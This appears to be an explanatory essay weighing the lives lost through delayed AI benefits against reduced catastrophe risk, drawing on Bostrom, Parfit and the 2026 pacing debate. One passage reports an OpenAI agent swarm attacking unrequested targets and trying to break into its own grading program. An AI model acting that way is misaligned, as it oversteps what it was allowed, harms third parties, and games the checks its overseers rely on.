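# Delayed and forfeited benefits of AI, and the claims of people alive today

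## Slowing AI: what is at stake and the terms used

People who want to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly want time to learn how to keep very capable systems under control before anyone builds them. If AI is going to speed up medicine, science and economic growth, slowing it would delay cures and wealth, and some people would die before either reached them. Philosophers and economists have tried to weigh these losses against a lower chance of disaster, and since September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies have been arguing in public about how fast to go.

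Suppose AI finds a cure for pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that often kills within five years of diagnosis. On the fastest path, the cure reaches hospitals in January 2032, but a slowdown delays it to January 2033. One patient, in the early stages of the disease, is still alive in 2033, takes the drug and recovers. The delay harms her, because she spends another year short of breath, but she still gets most of the drug's benefit. This is a *postponed benefit*, a gain that arrives later than it would have, for someone who is still alive to receive it.

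Another patient on the same ward dies in August 2032. His loss is a *forfeited benefit*, meaning a gain that a particular person never receives because they die before it arrives. People who say that slowing AI kills, as the investor Marc Andreessen did in a 2023 manifesto, are thinking of patients like him.

Now suppose the cure never comes, either because an AI disaster in 2031 killed the patients and the chemists or because governments permanently banned the necessary research. The cure is then a *foreclosed benefit*, a gain that nobody ever receives because a catastrophe or a permanent ban has made it impossible. The disaster is worse for the patients, since under a ban they would still live out the lives they would have had without the drug. Either way, every later patient also goes without the cure, including people not yet conceived in 2032.

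Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease for which a cure came only a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. He begins his argument for building AI more slowly with both facts.

### Measuring the loss

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, from reading scans to running a research programme. The definition covers only thinking. An AGI might design a drug in an afternoon, but people would still need laboratories, volunteers and months of waiting to find out whether it worked.

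*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. People's largest hopes for AI (an end to most disease, perhaps to ageing) and their largest fears both concern superintelligence, so delaying it would delay both the possible benefits and the possible harms.

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A plague that killed a tenth of the world would not be one if the survivors rebuilt. A permanent worldwide tyranny might be one even if it killed no one.

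A *mortality hazard* is the chance of dying per year. A constant hazard of 1/40, or 2.5 percent, gives a life expectancy of 40 years, though real hazards rise steeply with age and illness. If 1,000 people with a hazard of 1/40 wait a year for a treatment, the benefit is postponed for about 975 of them and forfeited by the roughly 25 who die during that year. Among 1,000 very sick patients with a hazard of 1/4, about 250 forfeit it.

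A *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY, is one year of life weighted by how good it is, with full health at 1 and death at 0. If untreated fibrosis rates 0.5 and life after the cure rates 0.9, the patient who waited a year lost 0.4 QALYs, provided the drug works as well a year late. If the man who died would have lived twenty years at 0.9 with the cure, he lost 18 QALYs, minus the third of a QALY he got from his last eight months. His loss is more than forty times hers. The weights are invented, but only very odd ones would make the two losses similar.

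Whose losses count depends on one's moral view. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, which here usually means people alive now. Extinction is then terrible because it would kill some eight billion of them, and the deaths of patients waiting for a cure count in the same way. Philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence starts from a view of this kind.

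An *impersonal view* also counts the lives of people who may or may not come to exist. On this view, the loss from extinction includes every future generation as well as the present one, and the loss from a year's delay looks tiny by comparison. Two people who agree on every fact about the drug and the danger can therefore still disagree about whether to wait.

### Bans, pauses, pacing and held releases

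A *slowdown* is any deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier AI development, where "frontier" means the most capable models that exist. The term covers policies with very different effects on patients.

A permanent ban on some AI systems would forfeit any benefits that only those systems could have delivered. The loss depends on where lawmakers draw the line. Chemists could still look for drugs with weaker models if only superintelligence were banned, but patients would lose much more if the ban covered anything beyond today's models. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that US senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a forced pause and a law against the most advanced AI.

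A pause is a set period during which developers stop training new frontier models. Doctors and researchers keep the models they already have, so a pause delays only the benefits that require the next generation of models.

Pacing is continued development at a limited rate. If a capability would arrive after time *t* at full speed, a pause of length *D* that begins now moves its arrival to *t* + *D*, while pacing at a constant fraction *r* of full speed moves it to *t*/*r*. At half speed, a capability that was six months away takes a year, and one that was four years away takes eight. A one-year pause therefore adds a year to every patient's wait, while pacing delays near discoveries a little and distant ones a lot if it lasts long enough.

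No one proposes a rule quite that simple, and people disagree about what "full speed" means. Much of the current argument concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, as explaining that to pause is to step on the brakes, while to pace is to refrain from bolting a rocket engine to a car already doing 65 miles an hour. If Eth is right about what pacing means, patients would wait longer than they would if recursive self-improvement went ahead and did not end in disaster. They might not wait any longer than they would if AI kept progressing at its recent rate.

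A regulator would also have to decide what to limit. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours a ceiling on risk itself, enforced by outside assessors, and gives as an example a rule that companies must incur less than 1 percent existential risk per month. That ceiling is hardly cautious, since a company that stayed just under it for a year would incur a total risk of about 11 percent.

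Delaying the deployment of a finished system does not, strictly, slow development. The model exists, and its makers may be using it while the public waits. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. Such a pause postpones the good that outsiders could do with a finished model. It protects against misuse by outsiders, but much less against a model that escapes its developers' control inside the company.

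### The pacing essays of autumn 2026

Amodei published the first essay on 12 September 2026. Two things had changed his mind about speed. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to break into the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet.

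His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
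3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Under the pacing Amodei proposes, companies would take adequate time to align their models (get them to act as their makers intend) and to safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He stressed that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress. He thinks the calls for a slowdown in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to show the faults that matter; studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Present models give researchers plenty to study. He believes that if developers had an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, and used it for alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

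The case for waiting depends mostly on that estimate, which is one well-placed person's judgement. The value of waiting also depends on the size of the initial risk. Halving a 20 percent chance of extinction is worth ten times as much as halving a 2 percent chance, but the same patients die during the extra year or two in both cases.

The other laboratory heads answered within hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the laboratory SpaceXAI, wrote that Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said that the details needed work. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needs pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, as Day reported in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (2026). Altman also said that progress would stay rapid but should be slower than it could be, and that safety measures have significant costs but "pacing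 will be well worth this cost," as Huamani reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

Others disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that every laboratory already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace on its own. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia saw no need for new laws because market forces were already at work. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing but did not want a handful of companies to control it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made that last point more forcefully, arguing that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down first without waiting for the government.

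Berkowitz quotes Amodei's concession that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian rivals, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed any further. If that lead is shorter than a year or two, getting the time he wants for alignment depends on his third step, which is also the hardest.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he thinks it is possible to build AI safely. He asks instead for federal legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

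Acting on its own, Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving later ones. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Unlike the hold on releases, the 14-day rule affects only how soon the next model comes, and need not keep a finished model from hospitals or other users.

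On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman set out their own position in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, partly to develop new treatments, and they want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Unlike pacing, a lasting limit of that kind would rule out any benefit that requires capability above it, for as long as the limit held.

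Critics who want more caution replied on 2 December. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that a federal law should let states go further and should not weaken companies' liability for harm, but found Anthropic's idea of good safety practice badly inadequate for superintelligence. The mathematician Olle Häggström had already compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the proposed speed in this comparison to 85 kilometres an hour.

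The arithmetic mostly supports Häggström. He assumes, optimistically by his own account, that six more generations of models follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540 days, which is roughly what he hopes for. Even that is an upper limit, since a company can continue its research with older models during each wait.

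## Why one delay is a postponement for humanity and a loss for those who die

In autumn 2026, AI companies and their critics argued over delays of a few weeks to a couple of years. Nick Bostrom had examined what is lost through such delays in *Astronomical Waste*, a short 2003 paper about technology in general. His answer depended on whether someone wants as much good in the universe as possible or has a first duty to people already alive.

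### Bostrom's argument for safety over speed

Bostrom begins with starlight. Almost all of it goes to waste, though a sufficiently advanced civilisation could use the energy to support people with good lives. The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. With lives of a century each, every second's delay in settling it costs roughly 30 trillion lives. (Bostrom also considers simulated people running on enormous computers, which pushes the loss to about 10³⁸ lives a century.)

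None of these people exists, so the delay harms nobody in the ordinary sense. The loss is an opportunity cost, meaning good that could have happened and did not. A total utilitarian still has to count it, because total utilitarianism judges an outcome by the sum of well-being in it, no matter whose it is. If each second of delay loses 30 trillion potential lives, speed seems to matter more than anything else.

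Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk matters more than avoiding delay. A delay would postpone settling the stars, but an existential catastrophe could prevent it permanently. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays anyone can realistically cause last years or decades. He concludes that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

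The algebra is short. Suppose humanity has *T* years of starlight to use, each equally good, and a probability *p* of surviving to use them. The expected value of the future is *pT*. Waiting *d* years to raise the probability by one percentage point makes it (*p* + 0.01)(*T* − *d*), and the two are equal when

*d* = 0.01*T* / (*p* + 0.01).

Since no probability exceeds 1, *d* is at least 0.01*T*, which is 10 million years if *T* is a billion. The same reasoning gives the *break-even risk reduction*, which is how much a year's delay must lower the risk of catastrophe to offset the loss it causes. For this total utilitarian, it is about one in a billion.

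The argument depends almost entirely on the size of *T* and on counting the billionth year as fully as the next one. Economists often discount future well-being by a fixed percentage a year. At a rate of 1 percent, a percentage point of risk is worth about one year's delay instead of 10 million. The philosopher Derek Parfit rejected such discounting, pointing out in *The Non-Identity Problem* (1984) that at 5 percent a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. His objection seems right, but a second reason for using a smaller *T* is harder to dismiss. If humanity faces a 0.1 percent chance of extinction every year from causes unrelated to AI, its expected future is only about 1,000 years, and a percentage point of risk is worth about ten years' delay, which is still much longer than any pacing plan proposes.

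Bostrom also assumes that the stars burn down at the same rate whatever people do. The philosopher Toby Ord examines that sort of assumption in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), where he imagines moving every kind of progress forward by a year. His reasoning also applies to delays. Suppose quality of life over humanity's whole history goes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, for a total of 15, and a delay makes the first period happen twice. If an outside event such as the death of the sun fixes the end date, the sequence becomes 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, and the total falls to 11. If humanity's own progress brings about its end, for instance through a weapon that people eventually invent, the delay postpones the end too, so the sequence becomes 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the total rises to 16.

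The claim that "humanity just gets everything later" is exactly true only in the second case, where the delay is a gain. In the first case, humanity loses its best period and repeats its worst. Ord does not say which kind of ending is more likely. His argument is about progress as a whole, and slowing AI alone could change the sequence itself as well as its timing.

*The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an asteroid that destroyed civilisation would leave nobody to use the stars, but AIs that had replaced people might go on to build an intergalactic civilisation of their own. A total utilitarian who thought that those AIs could have good lives would have to count them. This objection defeats Bostrom's conclusion only if the AIs' future would be almost exactly as good as the human one, or better. Even if it were 99 percent as good, reducing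 the risk of takeover by one percentage point would still be worth about 100,000 years of delay.

Bostrom's other answer is for *person-affecting utilitarians*, who don't count people who never come to exist. For them, the loss from extinction in 2003 would have been about 40 years of life, on average, for each of six billion people. Bostrom considered this a very important concern, in the same broad class as poverty, hunger and disease, but not one that overrides all others.

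Bostrom adds that some people alive now might survive long enough to benefit from treatments that halt or reverse ageing, and could then live for an extremely long time. That makes extinction much worse for them, because they have more to lose. It also makes delay worse, because they could die before the treatments arrive. Bostrom concludes that when speed and safety conflict, the total utilitarian should always choose safety, while the person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe.

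### Ten thousand people and one year

At roughly the world's current death rate, about 75 of every 10,000 people alive today die each year. Suppose AI could deliver a powerful set of new medicines this January, but a slowdown delays them until next January. Suppose also, generously, that the medicines would have reached all 75 in time and worked.

Those 75 people forfeit everything that later medicine would have given them, including treatments that nobody has thought of yet. The other 9,925 get the medicines a year late. Babies born afterwards grow up with the medicines whether or not there is a delay.

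Suppose, using invented but reasonable numbers, that the medicines would give each person 20 more years in full health, and that each survivor loses a tenth of a QALY by going without them for a year. The 75 who die would lose 1,500 QALYs in total, and the 9,925 survivors would lose about 990. The survivors' total is large, even though each of them might call the delay a nuisance.

A catastrophe that killed all 10,000 people would take the same 20 years from each of them, plus the 40 or so years that most had left anyway. The total loss would be nearly 600,000 QALYs, counting every year at full weight. If only these 10,000 people matter, the year's delay gains as many QALYs as it loses when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.4 percentage points. Better medicines would raise that figure, but never above 0.75 points on these assumptions, because the delay takes the extra years from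 only 75 of the 10,000 people who would lose them in a catastrophe.

The total utilitarian needed a reduction of about one in a billion, a threshold roughly four million times lower.

Suppose the medicines in this example were ten years away even at full speed. At a steady death rate, about 725 of the 10,000 people would die before the medicines arrived, with or without the delay. Only the 70 or so who die in the eleventh year would lose the benefit because of the delay.

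### The trouble with "only a delay"

If a town gets clean water in 1851 instead of 1850, the town gets it a year late, but a resident who died of cholera in between never gets it.

"Slowing AI is only a delay" conflates the effect on humanity with the effect on individuals. It is roughly true of humanity, which continues as its members die and others replace them. But "only" suggests that no one loses more than a year of waiting, which is false for 75 people in every 10,000. Parfit illustrates a similar ambiguity with a joke about a general who can always make his the winning side, either by winning his battles or by changing sides whenever he is about to lose. In the same way, patients can always "get the cure in the end" if those who die first no longer count as patients.

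People who want AI to go faster can make the opposite mistake and talk about the 75 as though humanity had lost the medicines for good. The meaning of Bostrom's phrase "astronomical waste" has shifted in the same direction. He used it for the loss caused by delay, but according to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, writers now typically use it for the loss from never reaching the stars.

Riccardo Amodei, the father of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, died in 2006 after a long struggle with a rare illness, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025). Dario, then a graduate student in theoretical physics at Princeton, switched to biology. In a podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said that the cure rate for his father's disease rose from 50 percent to roughly 95 percent in the three or four years after Riccardo died.

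Those figures give a rough estimate of what Riccardo Amodei lost. Out of 100 patients, the old treatment cured 50 and the new one would have cured 95. If the new treatment worked for everyone the old one cured, it would also have saved 45 of the 50 who died, so a patient who died under the old treatment would have had about a 90 percent chance of being cured by the new one. Humanity got the new treatment a few years later than it might have, but Riccardo Amodei died before it arrived.

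His son told the story in July 2025 while explaining why he gets very angry when people call him a "doomer" who wants to slow things down (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). He said in the same interview that he was warning about the risks so that nobody would have to slow down, but that he would want to slow down a lot if models advanced by a few years while alignment techniques stayed as they were. Fourteen months later he published his call for pacing.

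The two positions are compatible. His father's death is good evidence that a delay of a few years can mean death for a particular person, and people who favour a slowdown should not dismiss it. But it cannot settle how fast to build AI, because the treatment that arrived too late for his father carried no risk of killing everyone else.

### Who the later patients are

The babies born after the delay are a harder part of the example than they seemed. The medicines will be there for them, but they are not the same babies who would have been born without the delay.

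Each person grew from one particular egg and one particular sperm. Parfit argues that if your parents had not conceived you within a month of when they did, you would never have existed, and they might have had somebody else. M. A. Roberts notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* that even a split-second delay would very probably mean a different sperm, and so a different child.

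A slowdown in AI would change people's jobs, incomes, hospital stays and funerals, and therefore when couples meet and conceive. Parfit thinks the effects of any large policy spread in this way until, after a century or two, nobody in a community would have been born if the alternative had been chosen. He asks how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

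Two cases from Parfit's *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017) show why this matters. Ruth is pregnant, and her child will live to 80 if she takes a painless treatment but will otherwise die of a disease at 40. If she refuses the treatment, her child loses forty years. If Clare conceives now, her child will have the same disease and die at 40, but if she waits two months, she will have a child who lives to 80. Most people think Clare ought to wait. Yet if she doesn't, her child does not lose forty years, because waiting would have produced a different child. A choice can therefore seem clearly worse even though it is worse for no particular person, which Parfit calls the *non-identity problem*.

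Someone already in the womb when a slowdown begins is in the position of Ruth's child. If a cure comes too late for her, she forfeits it. Someone born in 2150 is in the position of Clare's child. If the slowdown leaves medicine in 2150 a year behind where it would have been, she is worse off than the people who would have lived in her place. But she has not waited a year for anything, because without the slowdown she would almost certainly not exist.

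A slowdown would change who is born after it begins, so the claim that "future people get it later" compares two partly different populations. Strictly, a slowdown postpones benefits only for people who would exist with or without it, meaning everyone alive when it begins and a shrinking share of those born in the decades after.

Philosophers disagree about how much it matters whether an outcome is worse for anyone in particular. Parfit held what he called the No Difference View, on which a lower quality of life for future people is just as bad when it is worse for nobody in particular. Others hold a Two-Tier View, on which it is still a reason for concern, but a weaker one. Still others accept that an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for no one. On that last view, the benefits that patients in 2150 would miss because of a delay don't count, and neither does the loss of every later generation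 in a catastrophe. Only the effects on the 75 and the 9,925 still count, along with the danger to all 10,000.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a dispute about the probabilities. Before anyone has decided how fast to build AI, any particular child of 2150 is extremely unlikely to exist, and perhaps equally unlikely whether AI is built quickly or slowly. If she does exist, she can expect to be better off on the path with better medicine. Someone who reasons this way can say that a delay is bad for her after all, at least in expectation.

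In 1984 Parfit suggested that in cases like Clare's, where the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than those who would otherwise have lived. This principle applies fairly well to a delay that leaves the size of later generations roughly unchanged, but not to extinction, which changes the number of people who ever live. Parfit later imagined a discovery that could give everyone alive a thousand years of life but would leave them unable to have children, so that human history ended with them. He thought this would probably be very much worse than a future with more people, although there would be nothing bad about it if an outcome can be worse only by being worse for someone.

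## Estimating deaths from a year of slower AI

In the example of 10,000 people, 75 died during the year of delay. At the same rate, about 62 million of the 8.3 billion people alive in 2026 would die in a year, or 170,000 a day. People who argue against slowing AI often cite the daily figure. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes a future without superintelligence in which "170,000 people die every day of disease, aging, and other tragedies".

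That figure counts everyone who dies. Only some of them would have lived longer if AI had come sooner, and nobody knows how many. A simple formula at least separates the measured numbers from the guesses.

### Who dies, and of what

The daily figure is well supported. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), a page kept current with United Nations data, puts deaths in 2025 at 63 million, or about 173,000 a day. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* (Schumacher, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) puts deaths in 2023 at 60.1 million, or about 165,000 a day. A 5 percent difference is unsurprising, because the estimates come from different teams and cover different years, and because many poor countries do not register every death, so demographers estimate the rest from surveys and models.

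Diseases of the heart and blood vessels cause 32 percent of deaths and cancers another 18 percent, according to Our World in Data's *Causes of Death*. All non-communicable diseases together account for about 75 percent, and infections for about 14 percent. Accidents cause around 4 percent, suicide 1.3 percent, and murder and war less than 1 percent.

*Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (Naghavi, Kyu and colleagues, 2025) found that the average age at death was 63.4 in 2023, up from 46.8 in 1990. The average was 86 for women and girls in Japan but 21.5 for those in Niger, because so many of the dead there were small children. Worldwide, 4.67 million children died before the age of five. Our World in Data points out that vaccines, basic drugs, rehydration and newborn care could prevent a large share of such deaths. Preventing them depends more on clinics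 and supplies than on new discoveries, so it is far from obvious that faster AI progress would save those children.

### How many people alive today will die while they wait

At 63 million deaths a year, 630 million people would die in ten years, which is 7.6 percent of the number alive now. Annual deaths are rising as the world ages, but some of those who die will be children not yet born. These corrections roughly cancel, so about 8 percent is a fair estimate.

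Population projections allow a better check of the 25-year estimate. Anyone under 25 in 2050 will have been born after 2025. *How many children under 5 worldwide?* (Liu, 2024) gives the UN projection for that group as 3.25 billion, and GeoRank gives a total population of 9.67 billion for the same year. That leaves about 6.4 billion survivors of the 8.2 billion people alive in 2025, so about 22 percent will have died. Interpolating between the two estimates gives about 17 percent after 20 years.

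The 40-year figure is rougher. About 39 percent of the world's people are already 40 or older, according to the UN age tables that Visic reproduces in *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries*. Most of them will die within 40 years. Some will live well past 80, but some people now in their twenties and thirties will also die within those 40 years, so about 40 percent seems right.

Bostrom's timing model uses a much simpler pattern of deaths. He gives people an average of 40 years left to live and assumes that their mortality hazard stays constant, at 1/40 a year, until AGI arrives. The difference from real populations is large:

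| Years from now | Estimated share of people alive today who will have died | Share under a constant hazard of 1/40 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 22% |
| 20 | 17% | 39% |
| 25 | 22% | 46% |
| 40 | 40% | 63% |

Most people are young, and their risk of dying is very low for decades before it climbs. A constant hazard matches the average lifespan but places many deaths too early. It implies about 207 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the true number, so it makes a short delay look much deadlier than it would be.

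The estimates in the middle column already allow for ordinary medical progress. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) projects that life expectancy at birth will rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to about 77.4 in 2054. If AI were about to end all deaths from disease and old age, roughly two in five people alive today would die before a 40-year ban ended, and fewer than one in a hundred would die during a one-year delay.

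### The formula

Four quantities determine how many deaths a slowdown would cause:

- *D* is the number of people who die each year.
- *e* is the fraction of those deaths that AI-enabled treatments would eventually prevent.
- *T* is the length of the delay to AI capability, in years.
- *s* is the *pass-through*, the share of that delay that shows up as a delay in treatments reaching patients.

If *s* is 0.5, a one-year delay to AI makes patients wait six months longer. The number of deaths attributable to the slowdown is then

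*D* × *e* × *s* × *T*.

The formula ignores how quickly the treatments spread because that speed doesn't change the total number of deaths caused by a year's delay. For example, they might prevent 10 million deaths in their first year, 20 million in their second and 30 million in every year after that. If everything happens a year later, they prevent none in the first year, then 10 million, 20 million and 30 million. The delay means 10 million fewer deaths prevented in each of the first three years, or 30 million in total, and no difference after that. If the treatments had reached everyone at once, the delay would have meant 30 million fewer deaths prevented in the first year and no difference afterwards, which is the same total.

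To prove this in general, let *f*(*t*) be the fraction of deaths that the treatments prevent at time *t*, rising from 0 to *e*. The slowdown changes this to *f*(*t* − *sT*). At any date after the rollout is complete on both paths, the slower path has prevented as many deaths in total as the faster path had *sT* years earlier. During those *sT* years, the faster path prevented *De* deaths a year, so the difference is *De* × *sT*, whatever the shape of *f*.

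This works only if the slowdown shifts the whole curve later without changing its shape. If health services used the extra year to train staff and build factories, the later rollout would be steeper and fewer people would die. If a temporary pause became a ban, the slower path would never catch up, and the death toll would grow every year.

A fixed lag for trials and approval does not reduce the number of deaths from a year of slower AI, though people sometimes argue that another year makes little difference because new drugs spend years in trials anyway. Suppose trials and approval always take eight years. If chemists design a drug in 2030, it reaches patients in 2038, and if they design it in 2031, it reaches them in 2039. The delay still causes a full year of extra deaths, in 2038 instead of 2030.

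The lag does change who dies. Many of today's oldest patients will be dead by 2038 on either path, so the delay does not harm them, and some of the people it harms have not been born yet. The lag may also increase the toll slightly, because *D* is growing. Ritchie and Mathieu report that the UN expects annual deaths to keep rising until they match births, and expects births to stay near 135 million a year for the next two decades.

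Unlike a fixed lag, a queue can absorb a delay. If hospitals could run only a certain number of trials a year and already had enough promising drugs to fill them until 2038, a year's delay in designing more might hardly affect patients, which would make *s* small. The actual value of *s* depends on trials, regulators, factories and clinics, and on whether AI could speed those up too.

### Three cases

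If AI would eventually prevent every death, and the whole delay reached patients, *e* and *s* would both be 1, and each year of delay would result in 62 million deaths. Attributing 170,000 deaths to each day of delay relies on these assumptions. AI would have to prevent deaths from drowning, murder and air strikes as well as cancer, in rural Niger as well as in Tokyo.

Bostrom assumes slightly less. After a successful launch of superintelligence, people in his model have the mortality of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, about 6 million of the world's 8.3 billion people would still die each year. On his numbers, *e* is therefore about 0.9, and with full pass-through a year's delay causes about 56 million additional deaths.

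For a middle case, let *e* and *s* both be 0.5. Heart disease and cancer cause half of all deaths, so this roughly describes a case where AI led to cures for both and half of any delay passed through to patients. Each year of delay would then lead to 15.5 million additional deaths. For comparison, Naghavi and colleagues estimate that Covid-19 killed 18 million people from 2020 to 2023. The extra year or two that Dario Amodei wants for alignment would lead to between 15.5 and 31 million deaths in this case, before counting any deaths that the safety work prevented.

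The estimated death toll approaches zero as *s* does. Anthropic's decision to put off training its next models by at least six weeks might be a case where *s* is small. If researchers can use a rival's model that is almost as good, patients may not wait any longer. With *e* at 0.5 and *s* at 0.02, a year's delay causes about 620,000 deaths, which is terrible but only a hundredth of the usual claim.

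The formula also works for one disease at a time. Ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart's blood supply, killed 8.9 million people in 2023, according to *The global burden of cardiovascular diseases attributable to high body mass index*. If an AI-designed treatment would prevent half of those deaths, and a one-year slowdown in AI delayed it by six months, the slowdown would lead to about 2.2 million more deaths. This narrower estimate is easier to check because cardiologists can at least debate which treatment it would be.

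Of the four inputs, only *D* is based on measurement. Governments or companies choose *T*, although a pause could easily last longer than planned. The values of *e* and *s* are assumptions, and the middle case sets both to one half because that makes the multiplication easy. If *e* could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 and *s* anywhere from 0.05 to 1, the estimate for a year's delay ranges from about 300,000 to 56 million deaths. The disagreement over whether 60 or 63 million people die each year matters very little by comparison.

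The value of *e* should also exclude deaths that doctors would have learned to prevent without AI. Naghavi and colleagues found that, adjusted for the ageing of the population, the death rate from ischaemic heart disease fell by 38 percent between 1990 and 2023, and that from stroke fell by 52 percent. If that progress continues, some patients whom a future AI might have saved will survive without it.

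### Years of life

Preventing a death with AI usually means postponing it. Someone who survives a heart attack in 2035 will die of something else later. The formula counts her once whether the treatment gives her five more months or fifty more years, so a death toll alone is a poor measure of how much people would lose.

Our World in Data notes that people who avoid dying of one cause tend to live longer and die of another. Each death has a single underlying cause in the mortality estimates, although people often die with several diseases. A man whose death is attributed to heart disease might have had a tumour that would have killed him the following year.

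Among adults, the risk of dying about doubles with every eight years of age. If a single cure prevents the same fraction *c* of deaths at every age, everyone has the risk of a person 8 × log₂(1/(1 − *c*)) years younger. As a rough estimate, life expectancy then rises by at most that many years.

| Cure | Share of deaths removed | Most it could add to average life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 18% | 2.3 years |
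| All diseases of the heart and blood vessels | 32% | 4.5 years |
| Both of the above | 50% | 8 years |
| All non-communicable diseases | 75% | 16 years |

Curing both heart disease and cancer would add more to life expectancy than the sum of the gains from curing each alone, because some people saved from one disease would die of the other if it weren't also cured. The gains go to the people who would have died of those diseases, so if they make up half the population, an average gain of 8 years across everyone means about 16 years for each of them.

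The risk doubles because people age. If a treatment restored people to youth and kept them there, the other causes of death would stay rare instead of killing them a few years later. Bostrom estimates life expectancy in that case by dividing 1 by 0.0007, the annual risk of death for healthy 20-year-olds, which gives about 1,400 years. He calls this conservative because superintelligence might also reduce accidents and infections. Such a treatment is still an extraordinary assumption, because nobody has yet stopped a person from ageing for even a decade. He also considers a more modest case in which ageing remains largely untreated and people gain only 20 years.

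Choosing between those two cases changes the estimated loss far more than any dispute about mortality statistics could. In the middle case, if 15.5 million people each lose 16 years of life, the total loss is about 250 million years. If they each lose 1,400 years, the total is about 22 billion years.

Rejuvenation also changes how much the age of the dead matters. A cure for one cancer gives a child many more years than it gives an 85-year-old, who is more likely to die soon of another disease. A treatment that made both of them biologically 20 would give each about the same number of years. The United Nations projects that by the late 2050s, more than half of all deaths will happen at 80 or older. That trend would reduce the average number of years lost per death if a delay held back only ordinary medicine, but it would make almost no difference if the delay held back rejuvenation.

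### The estimates in print, and the chance that AI goes well

Careful published estimates of deaths per year of AI delay are hard to find. Bostrom offers the obvious candidate, 170,000 deaths a day, as a description of life without superintelligence. It is an estimate of deaths caused by delay only if we also assume that AI would prevent all those deaths and that each day of delay would make patients wait a full day longer for the benefits.

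His paper in fact implies three different tolls for a year's delay, if the whole delay reaches patients:

| Basis | Deaths per year of delay | Hidden assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 170,000 deaths a day | 62 million | AI prevents every death |
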